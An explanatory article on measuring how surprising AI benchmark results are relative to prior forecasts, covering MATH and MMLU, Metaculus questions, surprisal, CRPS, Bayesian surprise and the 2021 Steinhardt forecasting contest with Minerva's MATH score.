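# Measuring How Surprising an AI Model Release Is Against Prior Forecasts

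## What it means for an AI release to be surprising

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new AI models several times a year and usually publish each model's scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. Researchers, investors and governments use the scores to judge how fast AI is improving. They have reason to change their minds only to the extent that a score differs from what they expected. Forecasters therefore call a release surprising when its results differ from a prior, meaning the probabilities that a person or group assigned to possible results before the actual ones came out. Measuring this difference requires a result that outsiders can check, which benchmarks provide, and a record of the expectation, which dated forecasting questions provide.

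### Benchmarks and the state of the art

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The state of the art on a benchmark is the best credible score any system has reached by a given date. Many of the recorded forecasts since 2021 are about two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU.

MATH consists of 12,500 problems from American school mathematics competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. One asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can pick from a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones (the answer is seven). A model must write its own answer, and a program checks it, accepting equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gave 20 of the problems to each of a handful of university students, who had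 an hour and worked by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The best language model scored 6.9% on the test problems. The researchers extrapolated from the slow gains that came with size and estimated that a model would need around 10<sup>35</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reach 40%. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, had 175 billion. They concluded that large gains would need new algorithms.

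*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Graduate students collected the questions from free sources such as practice papers for medical licensing exams. They range from elementary school to professional level. One mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100, with 75, 76, 22 and 23 as the options. A professional medicine question gives a patient's blood results after thyroid surgery and asks which vessel was damaged. Non-specialists hired online averaged 34.5%, and the researchers estimated, partly by guesswork, that experts would score about 89.8%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the best model they tested scored 48.9%.

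The answer format affects what these percentages mean. Blind guessing earns 25% on MMLU and almost nothing on MATH, so a score of 44% is modest on MMLU, but on MATH it would exceed the score of the student who disliked mathematics. Testing conditions also affect scores. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU when each prompt began with up to five sample questions and answers, but Hendrycks and colleagues measured about 37.7% for the same model without them. A state-of-the-art claim is therefore credible only if the systems were tested in the same way. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) still uses five-sample MMLU results, covering 4,272 models, but it leaves out the "miscellaneous" subject, so its averages do not exactly match the usual 57-subject ones.

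### Putting an expectation on record

Early AI forecasts often could not be checked. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) observes that their most common target was machine intelligence in general, which has no agreed metric. It contrasts them with a 1995 chess forecast by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997.

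Modern forecasting questions specify in advance what would count as the event happening. The forecasting website Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, tells authors to define their terms, name an authoritative source for the result where one exists, and plan for problems such as a source that stops publishing. It also recommends a test that it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could read the question and say definitively whether the event had happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, but a question about whether the US will lose first place in a particular ranking of national output before 2050 passes.

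Each question also has an open date, when forecasting starts; a close date, after which nobody can change a forecast; and a resolution date, when the organisers expect to know the outcome. The organisers resolve a question by declaring its outcome, and the forecasters then receive their scores. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), for instance, opened on 4 July 2022, closed on 29 June 2025 and was scheduled to resolve two months later. The choice of date can decide whether a forecast looks good or bad. Steinhardt (2022) points out in *AI forecasting one year in* that, in a contest that began in 2021, the MATH score that settled the first year's question came out on the day the question fell due. A delay of one day would have greatly changed the recorded result.

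When a question has a numerical answer, a careful forecaster gives a forecast distribution, which assigns probabilities to all the possible outcomes instead of naming a single best guess. Metaculus users do this by adjusting a curve with a slider. Suppose a forecaster thinks the best MATH score next June is as likely to fall below 60% as above it, with a 5% chance of a score under 45% and a 5% chance of one over 80%. The median of the distribution is then 60%, and the 90% interval runs from 45% to 80%. A result of 78% would be well above the median but inside the interval. Even when a forecaster's probabilities are sound, about one result in ten will fall outside such an interval, so a single miss is weak evidence that the probabilities were wrong.

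The width of a forecast interval is as informative as the median. Two people may both have a median of 60%, one with an interval from 57% to 63% and the other with an interval from 30% to 90%. A score of 75% would be a serious error for the first forecaster but quite ordinary for the second. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

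### Why an expected result changes nothing

Probability theory sets a strict limit on how much anyone can expect to learn. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

The left side is today's probability of H. The right side is the average of the probabilities the person would hold after seeing E and after not seeing it, each weighted by how likely that case is. Writers on the forum LessWrong call this rule conservation of expected evidence. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* lists its older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

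*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) illustrates the rule with an example. A reader who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election is about to open the newspaper that will settle it. There is a 99% chance that the reader's confidence will rise to 100% and a 1% chance that it will drop to zero. The average of those outcomes, weighted by probability, is 99%, the reader's current confidence. The rule allows the direction of the change to be almost certain in advance, though many people think it doesn't. It requires the expected change to be zero, so a likely small rise has to balance an unlikely large fall.

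Carlsmith's second example concerns AI. He imagines someone in 2023 who is 80% sure that a future GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, this person will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it is not, at 10%. Their current estimate should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. On release day it will probably rise by 8 points, but it may fall by 32. If the person were instead certain that GPT-6 would be scary smart, their current estimate would already be 50%, and the release would not change it. Similarly, a share price does not jump on good profits that everyone foresaw, because buyers had already priced them in. An AI result is priced in when people's expectations (or market prices) reflect it before the official announcement.

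The rule limits how likely a large increase in someone's probability can be. If the probability is now *c*, and there is a chance *p* that it will later be at least *x* times *c*, then the average of its possible later values is at least *p* times *x* times *c*. That average has to equal *c*, so *p* can be at most 1/*x*. For example, someone who gives an outcome a 1% chance cannot consistently think the next model is more than 50% likely to raise that figure to 2%.

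People easily break the rule that their current estimates should match the ones they expect to hold later. In an earlier report, Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. Together, these figures implied that if such systems existed, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he decided that 5% was too low. This correction assumes that his later reaction would deserve trust. Someone afraid of flying can predict that a crash will feel more likely once they are on board, but this gives them no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith treats whether to trust a later reaction as a matter of judgement, though he generally trusts his better-informed future self.

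He also distinguishes feeling surprised from seeing something he had thought unlikely. In April 2023 he read a paper about an experiment that put 25 AI characters in a small simulated town, and he felt more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have given a very high probability to seeing such an experiment. He says his gut "lost points", since the paper had only made vivid something he already expected.

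### Whose expectations count

The same score can be news to the public, roughly what specialists expected, and weeks old to the staff who ran the test. Suppose everyone agrees that AI is 60% likely to write most software by 2030 if a new model scores 70% or more on some benchmark, and 20% likely if it scores lower. A member of the public gives the high score a 5% chance, so their forecast starts at 22%. A specialist gives it a 60% chance and starts at 44%. An employee who has seen the score is already at 60%. When the company announces the high score, the public member's forecast rises by 38 percentage points, the specialist's by 16 and the employee's by none, and all three have reasoned correctly.

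Anyone who claims that a release "surprised everyone" should name the group that was surprised. Steinhardt, a co-author of both the MATH and MMLU papers, reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that he paid professional forecasters to predict MATH scores and thought their predictions were aggressive, but actual progress was faster. He argues that the median machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters, because his own views were already bolder than his colleagues' and at least one person had dismissed MATH as pointlessly hard. He concedes that this evidence is indirect, because no researchers had registered predictions. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) could compare several prior forecasts of the same scores, including those of his paid forecasters, the Metaculus crowd and himself.

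How surprising a result is also depends on when the forecast was made. In December 2021, Barnett (2021) opened a Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, on the best score by 2025. When it closed on 1 January 2025, the community forecast was 95%, and the result was 94.8%. This was almost no surprise relative to the closing forecast, because by then forecasters could look up nearly all the scores that mattered. It was very surprising relative to what the creators of MATH had expected in early 2021 from larger models alone. But they had allowed that new algorithms might achieve what larger models could not, so the score by itself does not show that their reasoning about size was wrong.

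Specialists' forecasts can become outdated within weeks. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses its writer's mid-January forecast of the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI models would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. By early March the forecast looked clearly too low. Release-day surprise is the gap between a model's result and what people expected immediately before the launch, so the January forecast would have been the wrong baseline for a model launched that spring. It would still be a fair test of how well an expert could predict a year ahead.

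### Impressive, large and unexpected results

Coverage of a launch often conflates how good a result is, how much it improves on earlier results, and how far it is from the forecast. The 94.8% score on MATH was impressive by a human standard, since an Olympiad gold medallist had scored 90%, though on only 20 problems and with only arithmetic errors. But it almost exactly matched the crowd's final forecast.

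A large improvement can be just as unsurprising. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the 2025 outcomes. The survey covered FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems), SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs to fix), Cybench (tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions), and OSWorld (simple computer-use tasks).

| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Gain (points) | Outcome minus forecast (points) |
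|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | +38.7 | +0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | +25.9 | −7.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +47.0 | +20.0 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +48.1 | +12.6 |

The FrontierMath score rose twentyfold and was within a point of the median forecast. The SWE-bench Verified score rose by nearly 26 points, but anyone who held the median forecast should have concluded that progress was a little slower than they had expected. The Cybench and OSWorld scores rose by almost the same amount, but the Cybench score was further above its forecast.

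The gain depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey, and the rise from there to 40.7% is less than 17 points. The last column avoids this problem because it compares the outcome only with the forecast, but medians still don't show how sure the forecasters were. The 20 extra points on Cybench would mildly surprise someone whose 90% interval ran from 35% to 90%, but would severely surprise someone whose interval stopped at 70%.

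## How surprise is calculated

Statisticians, economists and neuroscientists have devised measures of surprise that account for how sure a forecaster was. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions that researchers use to explain how people's brains and behaviour respond to unexpected events. It classifies them by how much of a person's beliefs each one requires. Some need only a best guess. Others need the probability the person gave to what happened, and the most demanding need a probability for every hypothesis the person holds about what produces the events.

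A model score of 75% would surprise the two forecasters from the previous section by very different amounts. Both have a median of 60%, but their 90% intervals are 57–63% and 30–90%. If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped), their standard deviations are 1.8 and 18.2 points.

| Measure | What it is | Narrow forecaster | Wide forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome minus median | Gap in points | 15 | 15 |
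| Standardised surprise | Gap in standard deviations | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Outcome percentile | Share of the forecast below the result | Over 99.99 | 79 |
| Surprisal | Bits, for a score that rounds to 75% | 50 | 6.0 |
| Continuous ranked probability score | Error of the whole distribution, in points | 14.0 | 8.9 |

### Distance from a best guess

The easiest measure to calculate is the outcome minus the forecaster's median, which needs only one number from the forecaster. It is 15 points for both people here, even though their intervals differ. It also has no common unit across benchmarks, so it can't show whether 15 points on a mathematics benchmark is a bigger surprise than three extra hours on a measure of how long a task a model can complete.

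Economists have the same problem with official statistics. In April 2015 the Bloomberg survey forecast was 245,000 new US payroll jobs, and the official figure was 126,000. To judge whether a shortfall of 119,000 jobs is large, and to compare it with a surprise in, say, inflation, economists calculate a standardised surprise:

$$z = \frac{x - m}{\sigma}$$

Here *x* is the released figure, *m* is the consensus forecast and σ is the standard deviation of past gaps between the two. *Macroeconomic news announcements, systemic risk, financial market volatility, and jumps* credits this kind of measure to Balduzzi, Elton and Green (2001). If past gaps had a standard deviation of 60,000 jobs, the 2015 figure would score about −2.

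Economists can calculate σ from a long series of past gaps between forecasts and a monthly statistic. A benchmark may have only a year or two of forecasts before models approach full marks, so analysts of AI results often have to divide by the forecaster's own standard deviation, which measures how wrong the forecaster expected to be rather than how wrong forecasters have been. Someone who gives very vague forecasts will therefore almost never have a standardised surprise above 1.

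A single measure of spread also works poorly for lopsided forecasts. If the median is 60% and the 90% interval runs from 45% to 80%, scores of 78% and 42% are equally far from the median, but only 78% is inside the interval.

### Percentiles and probabilities

The outcome percentile is the share of the forecast distribution at or below the actual result. For a result *x*, it is 100 × *F(x)*, where *F(x)* is the probability the forecaster gave to a score of *x* or less. The percentile also works for lopsided forecasts. The 75% score is at the wide forecaster's 79th percentile, so this person gave about a one-in-five chance to a score at least that high.

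Percentiles are less useful at the extremes. For the narrow forecaster, scores of 75% and 95% are both above the 99.99th percentile, although 95% is much further from what they expected. Percentiles near the middle can also mislead. A forecaster might think a company's model will score around 90% if the company solves a technical problem and around 30% if it doesn't, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. A score of 60% would then be at the 50th percentile, which normally indicates an unsurprising result, even though this forecaster thought it almost impossible.

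Surprisal handles this case correctly because it depends on the probability of the result itself:

$$s(x) = -\log_2 P(x)$$

Surprisal is measured in bits. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits, and each further halving adds another bit. The surprisals of independent events add up. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that a simpler measure, one minus the probability, always ranks outcomes in the same order as surprisal. But its values bunch together for rare events. Events with probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 get 0.99 and 0.999, while their surprisals are 6.6 and 10 bits.

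Surprisal gives no credit for a near miss. If a model scores 75% and two people had each given that score a probability of 1%, the surprisal is 6.6 bits for both, even if one had put the remaining 99% on scores between 70% and 80% and the other had put it on scores between 20% and 30%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) reports that statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability a scientist attaches to a small interval around the true value should count. Atmospheric scientists have preferred scoring rules that also give credit for probability placed near the true value. Such rules seem better suited to benchmarks, since someone who expected 74% had understood much more about AI progress than someone who expected 25%.

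### Scoring the whole forecast

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives them a worse one.

Many plausible scoring rules encourage forecasters to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster thinks a high score has a 32% chance, and the organisers give a reward equal to the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. An honest report earns 0.32 × 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.68, or 0.56, on average. A report of 0% earns 0.68, so the rule encourages exaggeration. Surprisal, treated as a penalty, is strictly proper, meaning that only an honest report minimises the expected penalty. The same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.90 bits after reporting 32% and 1 bit after reporting 50%. A report of 0%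 makes the expected penalty infinite, because the high score might happen. Standardised surprise isn't a proper rule, since forecasters can always reduce it by claiming to be less sure than they are.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts how researchers in the 1970s developed proper scoring for meteorology, economics and psychology. One product of that decade was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which Matheson and Winkler described in 1976:

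$$\text{CRPS}(F, x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(y) - \mathbf{1}\{y \ge x\}\big)^2 \, dy$$

*F(y)* is the forecaster's probability that the score will be *y* or less. The term **1**{*y* ≥ *x*} is 1 if the actual score *x* is *y* or less, and 0 otherwise. The formula squares the difference between the two and adds up the results for every *y*. If the model scores 75%, the wide forecaster had given a 71% probability to a score of 70% or less, which did not happen, so the squared error there is 0.50. They had given 86% to a score of 80% or less, which did happen, so the squared error there is 0.02.

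Gneiting and Raftery give an equivalent form that is easier to picture. The CRPS is the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. It is in the benchmark's units, and for a single figure with no uncertainty, it equals the absolute error. Someone who had said 60% would have a CRPS of 15 points, slightly worse than the narrow forecaster's 14.0. A narrow forecast scores better than a wide one only if it is accurate. If the model had scored 61%, the narrow forecaster would have beaten the wide one, with 0.6 points against 4.3.

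The CRPS has a drawback as a measure of surprise because it penalizes wide forecasts as well as unexpected results. The wide forecaster would have a CRPS of 4.3 points even if the model scored exactly 60%. Average scores are also hard to compare unless the forecasters answered the same questions, because some questions are easier. Weather forecasters deal with this by calculating a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than a reference, such as the historical record of 4 July temperatures in Seattle. Forecasters of AI progress could use "no improvement" or a straight trend line as the reference. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even if the underlying scoring rule is proper.

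### Surprising results that change nothing

None of these measures shows whether a result should change anyone's mind about AI. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measure surprise as the change in an observer's beliefs. They compare the prior with the posterior, the probabilities that the observer holds after seeing the evidence, using a formula called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

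$$\text{Bayesian surprise} = \sum_H P(H \mid E)\,\log_2 \frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H)}$$

For each hypothesis *H*, the fraction is the probability of *H* after seeing the evidence *E* divided by its probability before. The formula takes the logarithm of each fraction and averages the results, weighting each by the hypothesis's new probability.

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.7 to "trend", the hypothesis that AI continues to improve at its recent rate, and 0.3 to "fast progress", the hypothesis that progress has sped up. The next model has a 0.6 probability of a high score under fast progress and 0.2 under trend, so the overall probability of a high score is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.32. If the model gets a high score, the surprisal is 1.64 bits. The probability of fast progress rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.32, or 0.56, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.21 bits.

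| Result | Probability if fast progress | Probability if trend | Overall probability | Surprisal (bits) | New probability of fast progress | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 1.64 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| No high score | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Odd result | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.30 | 0 |

If there is no high score, the probability of fast progress falls to 0.18. The average of 0.56 and 0.18, weighted by the chances of the two outcomes, is still 0.3, as conservation of expected evidence requires. Bayesian surprise is positive for a change in either direction, so its average is above zero. That average, 0.11 bits, is how much the forecaster can expect to learn from the release.

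A result changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under them. A high score that is three times as likely under fast progress as under the alternative changes the odds of fast progress from 3:7 to 9:7. A model might instead do better on a benchmark's hardest questions than on its easiest ones. This is far less probable than a high score, but it is equally improbable under both hypotheses, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Modirshanechi and colleagues' taxonomy includes a version of this ratio called the Bayes Factor surprise, which measures how strongly an observation suggests that the environment has changed.

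Itti and Baldi use a case like the odd result to argue that improbable events can be false alarms. Their other example is a screen of randomly coloured pixels, which keeps stimulating simple visual detectors but quickly stops being surprising. They tested their measure by recording the eye movements of eight people watching video clips. About 72% of gaze shifts went to places that their model rated as more surprising than average, and the measure predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next best measure. The model assumed only simple beliefs about patches of an image, so the study is evidence about visual attention, not about how forecasters reason.

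*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* splits surprisal exactly into Bayesian surprise and remaining uncertainty, which is how improbable the result still seems after the observer has updated. For the high score, the 1.64 bits of surprisal are 0.21 bits of Bayesian surprise plus 1.43 bits of remaining uncertainty. For the odd result, Bayesian surprise is zero and all 4.32 bits are remaining uncertainty. Remaining uncertainty cannot be negative when the possible results have ordinary probabilities, so Bayesian surprise can be much smaller than surprisal but never larger.

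Bayesian surprise depends on which hypotheses the forecaster has considered. Suppose they also give a 2% chance to a third hypothesis, that the test questions leaked into the model's training data, and think a leak would make the probability of the odd result 0.9. Seeing that result then raises the probability of a leak from 2% to 27%, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.70 bits instead of zero.

Bayesian surprise can also be small because the observer is stubborn. Someone who gives fast progress a 1% chance will raise it only to 3% after a high score, a Bayesian surprise of 0.02 bits. Modirshanechi and colleagues therefore put measures that correct for confidence in a separate category. One of these compares the person's prior with what someone with no initial preference would believe after seeing the result. It gives 1.9 bits for the stubborn person and 0.64 for the forecaster who started at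 30%. They also reverse the order of the prior and posterior in the formula for Bayesian surprise, which changes that forecaster's value for the high score from 0.21 bits to 0.20. The difference can be large when beliefs change a lot.

### Exact scores, ranges and thresholds

A smooth forecast curve gives zero probability to any exact score. The curve's height is a density, or probability per unit, so it depends on the unit. At 60%, the narrow forecaster's density is 0.22 per percentage point, or 22 if scores run from 0 to 1. Putting these numbers into the surprisal formula gives 2.2 bits and −4.5 bits for the same forecast and result. Calculating surprisal therefore requires the probability of a range, such as all scores that round to 75%.

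Surprisal also depends on how finely the score is rounded. For the wide forecaster, a score of 75% has a surprisal of 6.0 bits if the company rounds to whole points and 9.3 bits if it rounds to tenths. Even 60%, the score this forecaster considered most likely, has a surprisal of 5.5 bits when rounded to whole points, so only 0.5 of the 6.0 bits come from the result being unexpected.

A forecaster can also get an excellent logarithmic score on a density forecast without knowing anything extra about AI. For example, scores on a benchmark with 50 equally weighted tasks can only be multiples of 2%, so a forecaster could put tall, thin spikes of density on those values. Gneiting and Raftery say that this problem emerged in a 2005 competition on predicting uncertainty. Contest organisers can avoid it by asking only for probabilities of the attainable scores, or by using the CRPS.

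Another common error is to confuse the probability of exactly a given score with the probability of at least that score. The wide forecaster gave a 1.6% probability to a score that rounds to 75%, but 21% to a score of 75% or more, so quoting the smaller number makes an ordinary result seem very surprising.

The distinction also affects how far beliefs should change. In the two-hypothesis example, suppose a high score means 70% or more. Normal curves with a standard deviation of 10 points match the example's probabilities if they are centred on 72.5% for fast progress and 61.6% for trend. Someone who learns only that the model passed 70% should raise the probability of fast progress from 30% to 56%. Someone who learns that it scored exactly 71% should raise it only to 40%, because that score is not much less likely under trend than under fast progress. A score of 90% should raise it to 84%.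 The exact score is better evidence if the forecaster has a full distribution for each hypothesis.

### Score ceilings

No model can score more than 100%, but the wide forecaster's normal curve gives a 1.4% probability to scores above that. More importantly, equal gains in points don't represent equal progress near the ceiling. A rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, while a rise from 94% to 99% removes five sixths of them. Analysts often convert a score *p*, written as a fraction, to the logit scale:

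$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, the rise from 50% to 55% is 0.20 units and the rise from 94% to 99% is 1.84.

Converting scores to the logit scale can change how large one forecast miss looks relative to another. In Epoch AI's comparison of 2025 forecasts, the OSWorld miss (+12.6 points) looks much larger than the SWE-bench Verified miss (−7.1 points), but on the logit scale they are almost the same size (+0.57 and −0.55). Cybench remains the largest miss, at +1.03.

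The logit scale has its own weaknesses. A perfect score is infinitely high on it, and near the ends a single task can matter a great deal. On a 50-task benchmark, going from 48 correct answers to 49 adds 0.71 units, while going from 25 to 26 adds 0.08. Benchmarks can also contain questions with wrong answer keys, so the practical ceiling may be below 100%. Standardised surprise and the CRPS differ between the raw and logit scales, but percentiles and the surprisal of a given range do not, which is a good reason to prefer these two measures for high scores.

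### Benchmarks that rise together

Companies often report results on many benchmarks at once, but several high scores are not independent pieces of evidence, because a better training method may raise a model's scores on mathematics, coding and computer use together. Suppose a model scores high on three benchmarks, each with the probabilities from the two-hypothesis example. If the three results are independent under each hypothesis, each one triples the odds of fast progress, and its probability rises to 92%. If a model that does well on one benchmark always does well on the others, the second and third results add nothing and the probability stays at 56%. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases.

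The same correction applies to standardised surprises. If *n* results have an average correlation of ρ, their combined surprise is

$$z_{\text{combined}} = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_n}{\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}}$$

Four results that are each one standard deviation above the forecast give a combined surprise of 2.0 if they are independent, or about the 98th percentile. If their correlation is 0.8, the combined surprise is 1.1, or about the 86th percentile.

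*Surprise and Uncertainty Indexes* (Scotti, 2013) combines the surprises in a set of economic releases into a weighted average. Each statistic's weight depends on how much it contributes to an index of business conditions. AI forecasters could combine surprises across benchmarks in a similar way, or they could forecast a combined index directly. A forecast of the index would already include the forecaster's view of how closely the benchmarks move together.

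### Forecasts that are too narrow

An outcome with a surprisal of 50 bits is as improbable as fifty heads in a row from a fair coin. Nobody knows enough about a future benchmark score to justify odds like that, so the narrow forecaster's figure is mainly evidence that the curve was overconfident. It is poor evidence that AI progress has been extraordinary.

Reserving a little probability for being wrong can greatly reduce the surprisal of an unexpected score. If the narrow forecaster kept 95% of their probability on the original curve and spread the other 5% evenly between 0% and 100%, the surprisal of a 75% score would fall from 50 bits to 11. If the model had scored 60%, as they expected, this change would have added only 0.07 bits.

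Overconfidence is easier to see over many forecasts. If a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated, the outcome percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Too many results near both ends mean that the forecasts are too narrow, while too many near the top alone mean that the forecaster expects too little progress. A handful of questions is rarely enough to distinguish either problem from bad luck. Someone with well-calibrated 90% intervals has a 34% chance of missing at least one of four independent results and a 5% chance of missing two or more. If the four results always rise and fall together, the forecaster has a 10% chance of missing all four and otherwise misses none.

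## The 2021 forecasting contest and Minerva's score on MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, launched a contest to predict AI systems' scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. Ten months later a Google model called Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH, where the contestants had expected about 13%. Steinhardt concluded that progress had been surprising. Other possible explanations for the gap included a clumsy website and contestants who had little reason to try hard, and the contest produced enough evidence to test them.

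### Four benchmarks and four deadlines

Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. He asked for the best score that any system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2 and an adversarial version of CIFAR-10. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise actions in short videos. The CIFAR-10 version tests robustness, which is a model's accuracy at classifying small images that an attacker has altered to cause errors. The contest's other two topics concerned the computing power that countries and organisations would use.

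Each topic had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years. Hypermind typically pays forecasters according to a proper scoring rule, but the pools were fixed, so one contestant's gain was another's loss. Eli Lifland, a contestant with a strong forecasting record, complained that this discouraged people from sharing their reasoning. Most of the money was for the later years, with $3,000 of the $30,000 total set aside for the 2022 questions and $12,000 for those about 2025.

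The best MATH score during the contest was 6.9%. The crowd forecast 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, with a range of roughly 40% to 60% for 2025. Steinhardt wrote that the top of his own range for 2025 might not have reached 50%, and that the crowd's forecast had made him expect faster progress. Lifland predicted slower progress than the crowd on all four benchmarks.

### The scores on 30 June 2022

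| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast | Best score | Gap (points) | Gap (logit scale) | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 | Yes |

Steinhardt found it worrying that the only benchmark to fall short of its forecast was the one on robustness, because this suggested that AI systems were becoming capable faster than they were becoming safe. The evidence for this is weak, since the shortfall was less than 4 points and within the crowd's interval, and the contest had only one robustness benchmark.

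Minerva's score appeared on the day of the deadline, apparently by coincidence, and raised the record from about 7%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in*. If the deadline had been 29 June, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about 6 points too high, and people might have cited the contest as evidence that forecasters overestimate AI progress. But the crowd's 2021 forecast for June 2023 would still have been far too low, at 21% against a best score of 69.6%.

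Forecast errors can also be measured in years. The crowd had expected a score of about 50% in June 2025, so Minerva's score came almost exactly three years early.

### How Minerva raised the score

Minerva started as PaLM, a general-purpose language model that Google had presented in April 2022. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes what Google changed. Google trained PaLM further on scientific preprints and on web pages that contain mathematics, which together were about 5% as large as PaLM's original training data. Google also kept the formulas, which earlier developers had often filtered out when they collected text from the web.

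Google also used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked solutions and the model writes out its own steps before answering. It had the model attempt each problem many times and took the most common final answer. Wrong attempts tend to disagree because there are usually many more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so the correct answer can win the vote even if most attempts fail.

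Voting added almost 17 points, while the largest version, with 540 billion parameters, scored only 7 points more than a version with 62 billion. Without voting, the largest version would have scored about 33%, still more than two and a half times the crowd's forecast.

Minerva had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but its gains came mostly from better training text and a better way of answering. Its score is therefore consistent with Hendrycks and colleagues' view that size alone would not be enough, but it contradicts any expectation that the new methods would take many years to arrive.

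The contestants could not have looked up most of this in September 2021. The published MATH results came from GPT-2, trained on mathematics problems, and GPT-3, given only a few examples in its prompt. Neither used chain-of-thought prompting or voting.

### Did the website make the forecasts too narrow?

Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be, and the limit varied from question to question. Lifland objected to this when he published his forecasts in 2021, before the results were known. If the limit forced contestants to claim more certainty than they had, the website's design partly explains why two results fell outside the 90% intervals.

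The limit on width may explain the MMLU miss. Lifland later estimated a 40% chance that, without it, the MMLU score would have been inside his 90% interval. His MATH forecast had not reached the limit. He would have liked to give more weight to high MATH scores by combining several curves, as Metaculus allows, but he was 90% sure that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. If so, he gave a score that high less than a 5% chance, a surprisal of more than 4.3 bits.

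A rough calculation supports his distinction between the benchmarks. A normal distribution centred on the MMLU forecast of 57.1% needs a standard deviation of only 6.3 points for its 90% interval to include the actual score. One centred on the MATH forecast of 12.7% needs a standard deviation of 23 points, which would put a 29% probability on scores below zero. A sensible forecast could have included the actual MATH score of 50.3% in its 90% interval only if it had a long tail towards high scores.

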